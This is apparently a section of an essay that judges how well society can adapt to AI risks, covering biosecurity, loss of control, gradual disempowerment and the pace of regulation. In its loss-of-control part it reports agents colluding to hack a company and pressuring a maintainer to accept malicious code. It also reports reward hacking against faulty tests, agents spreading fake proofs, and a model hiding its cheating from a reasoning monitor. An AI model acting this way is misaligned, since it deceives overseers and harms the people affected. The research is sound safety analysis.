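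| Capable actors at control points | Partly. Big software makers can update millions of machines, but volunteers and schools struggle | Partly. Browser makers can switch quickly, but owners of old devices cannot |
| Resembles earlier cases | Partly. The flaws are familiar, but the speed is not | Partly. Earlier changes were similar but allowed more time |
| Means of response survive | Partly. Some attackers now destroy backups | Partly. Forged signatures could corrupt the updates that deliver the fix |

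On software flaws, the record so far mildly supports the view that society will absorb the threat. No disaster followed the Mythos announcement, early exploitation stayed flat through June, and defenders have repaired thousands of flaws that criminals might have found first. The main weakness is the long delay between releasing a patch and installing it, which Blaster and WannaCry exposed and which attackers can now exploit more easily.

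The same record gives little support for concluding that no unusual measures are needed. Anthropic held back its strongest model, committed up to $100 million to defence and gave selected organisations a head start. It is hard to know how 2026 would have gone if it had put the model on sale instead. The case for caution is stronger with encryption, because the first harm could be both invisible and permanent. Officials are at least acting before anyone has reported such harm, unlike the regulators of leaded petrol.

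The next annual reports from Verizon and Mandiant, which normally appear in spring, will be the first to cover the months after April 2026. If patching times have kept rising and early exploitation has also risen, the case for optimism about software flaws will look much weaker.

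## Do the same conditions hold for other risks from advanced AI?

Software flaws are the AI risk most like those society has already handled, because people can patch a program and rebuild a computer. Three other risks are less familiar. AI could help someone carry out a biological attack, developers could lose control of a capable AI system, and people could hand so many decisions to AI that they no longer control their own institutions. The seven indicators help to judge how far society could rely on adapting to each of these three risks. They do not measure how likely a risk is, so one that scores badly may still never occur.

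### AI-aided biological attack

History supports Kapoor and Narayanan's point that information alone does not make a biological weapon. In the early 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried several times to make one and failed, although it had money, laboratories and trained scientists. One barrier is the need for what biologists call "tacit knowledge", the know-how that people gain by working in a laboratory rather than by reading. AI would weaken this barrier if it could coach a beginner through the work.

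So far, AI has helped novices much more with work on a computer than with work in a laboratory. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight et al., 2026) compared novices who could use AI models with novices who had only the internet. Those with AI were about four times as accurate on eight sets of computer-based problems relevant to biosecurity.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in a real laboratory with 153 people who had little experience. About half had the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025, while the rest had the internet without AI. Over eight weeks, they worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. Only 4 of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it.

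So few people succeeded that the trial's results are compatible with AI cutting the completion rate to a quarter or raising it more than two and a half times. People with AI did better at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and an analysis pooling all the tasks put the benefit at about 1.4 times, though it could not rule out no benefit. Without AI, about one novice in fifteen finished the core tasks with a well-stocked laboratory and ordinary websites, so inexperience stops most beginners but not all of them.

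The models have also improved since then. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went through the participants' conversations and found that the 2025 models had made several serious mistakes that 2026 models no longer make. Part of the missing benefit was therefore due to bad advice rather than poor lab skills, so a new trial might find a larger effect. Jia, Bostock and Mak, in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, warn against treating laboratory inexperience as a security strategy. Both articles come from SecureBio, which works to prevent biological disasters and is therefore inclined to take the threat seriously.

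Automation could eventually replace some of the hands-on skill. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes AutoDNA, a Shanghai laboratory where AI agents turn plain-language requests into experiments and run the machines. People still had to build it, stock it and fix some of the breakdowns. Its demonstrations involved only DNA and related molecules, without living cells or animals, and did not test whether a novice could use such a laboratory to do harm.

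Companies that make DNA to order are an important check on its misuse. Many of them compare each order with a database of dangerous sequences and verify who is buying. But screening has long been voluntary in most countries. In a 2024 test by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, 36 of 38 suppliers filled disguised orders that they should have stopped.

Screening can improve much as a spam filter does. In October 2025, Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that AI design tools could produce versions of dangerous proteins that screening software missed. They had warned the industry before publishing, and the updated software caught about 97 percent of the designs most likely to work, so defenders adapted without anyone getting hurt.

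ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) summarises a policy analysis with nine layers of defence. Cutting off information and materials, including through screening, may stop a lone attacker, but it mostly cannot stop a state programme, which other countries have to deter instead.

| Indicator | Score | Reasons for a higher score | Reasons for a lower score |
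|---|---|---|---|
| First hit repairable | No | Many attacks would fail or stay small. The American anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people | A contagious disease could kill millions before a vaccine existed |
| Harm seen and traced soon | Partly | Scientists identified the COVID-19 virus within weeks | The FBI took almost seven years to name its suspect in the anthrax case |
| Response faster than threat | No | Several governments and vaccine makers aim to have a vaccine within 100 days of a new threat | Cases that double every three days would, on paper, grow from one to the whole world's population in 100 days |
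| Workable defence | Partly | Good masks, clean indoor air and vaccines work against many diseases | Many hospitals ran short of masks in 2020, and some diseases still have no vaccine |
| Capable actors at control points | Partly | DNA suppliers can refuse an order | Screening has gaps, and a state can make its own DNA |
| Resembles earlier cases | Partly | Natural epidemics call for the same tests, hospitals and vaccines | An attacker could strike several cities at once |
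| Means of response survive | Partly | Hospitals kept working in 2020 | A deadlier disease could keep essential workers at home |

Most of these scores would be about the same without AI, because they describe how badly societies cope with a fast epidemic. AI mainly affects how many people could start one. The low scores on repair and speed are therefore a reason to prepare before the first attack. Much of that preparation, such as cleaner indoor air and stocks of good masks, would also help against natural epidemics.

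### Loss of control

Losing control of an AI system means that it pursues goals its developers did not intend and they can no longer correct it or shut it down. No one has yet faced a catastrophic case, so our ability to adapt in time depends largely on whether smaller failures will give a usable warning first. Microsoft went through several worms before it turned on the Windows firewall by default, and it had the chance to improve its defenses after each one.

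Small failures are already common. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson describes two that involved groups of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own. In one, OpenAI agents secretly coordinated to hack another company. In the other, Anthropic agents pressured the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. Anderson concludes that agents that behave safely alone often behave unsafely in groups.

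A warning is useful only if people can act on it, and catching a failure does not always stop it. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems that each included a faulty test, which correct code would always fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass a test. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the faulty test. A cheating agent wrote code that produced the wrong answer the test expected. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each agent once for every round it took part in.

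When agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. In other experiments, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' code and whether an automatic check had accepted it. Among agents who saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work.

Vaid then kept the cheat the same and changed its label. Most agents copied it even when it was labelled "rejected". When an accepted cheat carried a note that an audit had reversed the decision and penalised the cheater, copying fell from 96 to 68 percent. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read every submission and rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record (34 percent) also cheated. That rate is far below 94 percent, so the reviewer's rejections clearly helped, but it is also far above 7 percent. One likely reason is that agents could still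 learn from a rejected cheat how to pass a test that every honest attempt had failed.

Warnings worked better before the system had accepted a cheat. When agents saw one teammate's cheat without any label, 61 of 80 cheated. One warning from an honest agent in the team chat reduced that number to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. But once the system had accepted a cheat, 82 percent of agents cheated despite a warning.

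Vaid also put a single cheater into networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours. In networks where the honest agents stayed silent, cheating on the first problem rose from 11 to 30 percent in three rounds. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so one cheater does not always lead others to cheat.

These results are limited because fourteen of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and Vaid usually planted the first cheat. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, which suggests that training can make a large difference. The experiments still show that people or software can notice a failure almost every time without stopping it. Vaid suggests checking work against hidden tests before accepting it. Nobody has yet tested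 whether deleting a rejected cheat from the record would stop the copying.

A Google DeepMind study shows how little time there may be to act. According to tbreak, 100 agents were working on 71 mathematical conjectures when one of them found a flaw in the program that checked their proofs. Fake solutions spread to all the remaining problems within 27 minutes. Other agents noticed, checked the fakes and filed complaints without human prompting, but Vaid points out that they had no tools to stop the spread.

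Developers may also get fewer clear warnings in future. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that the most capable AI models are becoming harder to oversee. Correcting models can make this worse. Vaid cites a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues in which a monitor read a model's written reasoning for signs of cheating. When the researchers used the monitor's verdicts in training, the model kept cheating but stopped revealing it in its reasoning. Like an antibiotic, a monitor becomes less effective when developers use it to treat the problem. They can keep it useful by not training on its verdicts, but then they need another way to fix what it finds.

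People who expect useful warnings can point out that companies will build many systems of intermediate ability before a truly dangerous one, and that at least some of these earlier systems should fail visibly. Opponents argue that a system would produce no small failures of the most important kind if it could recognise a test and had a reason to behave well until it could no longer be stopped. Both arguments could be right about different systems. Today's failures are good evidence of weaknesses in current training, but they cannot show that the next failure will also be small.

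| Indicator | Score | Reasons for a higher score | Reasons for a lower score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hit repairable | No | Developers have been able to stop the systems in incidents so far | A system that resists shutdown could also block repairs |
| Harm seen and traced soon | Partly | Reviewers catch many crude cheats | Models may hide their intentions or behave better during tests |
| Response faster than threat | Unclear | A company can switch off a model on its own servers within minutes | Agents can act and spread bad behaviour just as fast, and retraining takes much longer |
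| Workable defence | Partly | Hidden tests, early warnings and limited access reduce known failures | Nobody has shown that these work on systems far more capable than their overseers |
| Capable actors at control points | Partly | A few companies train the strongest models | They compete with one another, and open-weight models follow within months |
| Resembles earlier cases | No | Employers have long experience with staff who cheat | Staff cannot copy themselves or work thousands of times faster |
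| Means of response survive | Partly | People can keep backups and shutdown controls out of an AI system's reach | Companies increasingly rely on AI to write their code and monitor other AI |

### The gradual handover of decisions

People could also lose control without any AI system disobeying them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and governments serve people's interests largely because they depend on people. In the United States, about 60 percent of national output goes to workers and around 70 percent is consumer spending, so companies have to attract both workers and customers. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, who can refuse to cooperate.

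Suppose AI becomes cheaper and better than people at most work. One company lets it choose suppliers and staff, and competitors have to do the same or lose business. Less of the economy's income goes to workers, so their demands matter less to companies. AI firms use their growing wealth to influence politicians and public opinion. The government comes to rely mainly on taxes from those firms, and has less reason to listen to voters or educate their children. Each of these decisions may make sense for the person who makes it.

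Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that depend on oil revenue, which often become less responsive to their citizens. They add that people could grow richer during the change, which would make it easy to miss. The damage from leaded petrol similarly went unnoticed because it had come to look normal.

Voters, officials, courts, unions and journalists carry out the adaptation cycle, and they could force changes in the past partly because others needed their cooperation. If they lost that power, their earlier successes would be a poor guide to what they could still do. This loss would weaken the "we've adapted before" argument more directly than any other risk from advanced AI.

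Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse. In reality people notice, organise and fight back, and those who use a technology have choices about it. Jedlička borrows the historian Alex Roland's metaphor that technology opens a door and people decide whether to walk through. This is a good reason to doubt that any decline would be smooth. But Jedlička also thinks the expectation of powerful AI could itself set off serious conflict, much as a rumour of bankruptcy can cause a run on a healthy bank. Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI-powered surveillance and policing could make protest ineffective by the time most people wanted it.

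Norway is a counterexample to the comparison with oil states. It found large oil reserves in 1969, when its democracy was already well established, and it has remained democratic. Strong institutions can evidently survive a large influx of money that does not depend on workers. However, most Norwegians still work and pay taxes, so their government has continued to depend on them.

Another objection is that AI systems that really served their users would warn them about the danger. Kulveit and colleagues reply that making each system loyal is not enough. A manager's perfectly loyal AI adviser might correctly report that keeping human staff would bankrupt the company, and the manager would then replace the staff. A warning helps only if people can agree on rules that remove the pressure to replace people.

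Bernardi and colleagues suggest that governments could keep AI out of certain high-stakes jobs until it has proved trustworthy, require human approval, and protect whistleblowers. Governments could also remove harmful AI decision-makers from important posts, much as competition authorities act against companies that harm consumers. These measures need officials who still understand the work well enough to judge it, but Bernardi and colleagues note that people may come to rely on AI auditors to check AI decisions.

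| Indicator | Score | Reasons for a higher score | Reasons for a lower score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hit repairable | Partly | People can reverse one bad decision | They may not regain lost skills and bargaining power |
| Harm seen and traced soon | No | Researchers can track wages and count automated decisions | The economy could look healthy while people lost influence |
| Response faster than threat | Unclear | Slow adoption may give officials years to act | Each step may look too small to justify a law |
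| Workable defence | Partly | Laws can require human approval and audits | Approval becomes a formality if nobody has time to check |
| Capable actors at control points | Partly | Governments can restrict automated decisions | Countries and companies that hold back may fall behind rivals |
| Resembles earlier cases | Partly | Oil states and earlier automation offer some guidance | Earlier machines replaced particular tasks, not most kinds of thinking |
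| Means of response survive | No | Elections, courts and unions still have power today | The threat is that they gradually lose it |

The "no" in the last row depends on Kulveit and colleagues' argument, and there is little direct evidence for or against it so far. AI has not yet had large effects on employment, so nobody has seen how governments behave once they no longer need most workers.

### How fast is AI moving?

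All three risks are easier to manage if institutions have time, and one recent sign that they may have less comes from OpenAI. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports how well the company's models predict text after pretraining, the first stage of training. "Loss" measures how badly a model predicts, so lower is better.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, a group that tests AI models, fitted two straight lines to the pretraining losses of models released since 2022. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year from February 2026, roughly seven times as fast.

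The steeper line covers less than a year at one company, so it does not mean that AI is now becoming useful or dangerous seven times as fast. *gw's Shortform* (2026), a comment on the forum LessWrong, offers a simpler explanation: OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the steeper trend may not continue. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) notes that loss does not reflect the second stage of training, in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code. *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026) reports that two broader indices of capability show no such break in the trend.

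Even without a sudden break, progress has been faster than most people expected. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record on geopolitical questions, were among those who underestimated AI the most. AI experts also underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd had expected AI to reach 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94 percent by September. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics in about 2054. Todd reports that AI had solved hundreds of important open problems by October 2026.

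Some forecasts were too fast, including *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario of very rapid progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, and later data suggested 75 percent. Todd also notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic growth by now. Capabilities have arrived earlier than expected but broad economic change has not, so officials have more time to deal with the gradual handover than with loss of control.

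Measurement may become a problem as well. The title of a November 2026 update for METR by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describes AI R&D-relevant model capabilities as "improving rapidly" and "getting harder to measure". Difficulty measuring them would slow the first step of the adaptation cycle just when speed matters more.

### How fast are institutions moving?

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT appeared. The law's duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were to begin in August 2026 for some systems and August 2027 for others. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), in The National Law Review, reports that an amendment has postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The first duties will apply more than six and a half years after the proposal. A threat that doubled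 every six months would grow more than sixfold during the first 16-month delay alone.

The same amendment shows that lawmakers can respond faster to a narrow, obvious harm. It banned apps that make fake nude pictures of real people, and the European Commission announced that the ban had begun to apply in December 2026, about a year after the Commission proposed the amendment.

International plans are still at an early stage. On 23 November 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Al Jazeera. A week later the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human control of AI. Business Quarter reported that Burnham wanted international principles to come before a British AI bill. Even if both plans stay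 on schedule, countries will probably have agreed only on principles by the end of 2027, and will still have to turn them into working rules. This can take many years. Governments discussed autonomous weapons at the UN for 13 years before agreeing in November 2026 to start developing rules, and then gave experts two more years to write the text, The Science Diplomat reported.

The gap would widen if AI sped up research itself. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse argue that AI could drive a century of technological progress in less than a decade. People would face decades' worth of hard decisions within a few years. If the history of the atomic bomb had run ten times as fast, the three years from the start of the Manhattan Project to Hiroshima would have lasted less than four months, and the Soviet Union would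 have tested its first bomb about five months later. A strategist who took as long as Brodie did to publish a book about the bomb would have published it after the Soviet test.

Such a speed-up is uncertain, but AI would also help the people who respond. Bernardi and colleagues want governments to encourage companies to provide AI for defence. AI could also help officials analyse evidence and draft rules, and scientists design vaccines. In the model of the bank and its fraudsters, if AI doubled both the rate of new frauds and the rate at which staff blocked them, the number of open frauds would settle at the same level as before.

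Governments are unlikely to speed up that evenly. Suppose a new rule takes six months of analysis and drafting, then six months of negotiation. If AI makes only the first part ten times as fast, the whole process still takes more than six and a half months. MacAskill and Moorhouse also doubt that people can leave every problem to future AI, because some decisions will come before that AI is able to help.

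Officials could save more time by letting AI systems negotiate and approve decisions too. Anthropic observes that today's institutions assume human-speed oversight is enough, and it expects AI agents to take over some institutions entirely where the agents are faster or cheaper. Delegating decisions this way would shorten the response lag, but it would also bring about the handover that Kulveit and colleagues warn against. It is much safer for decisions that people can check and reverse, such as blocking a suspicious payment, than for a decision to use force.
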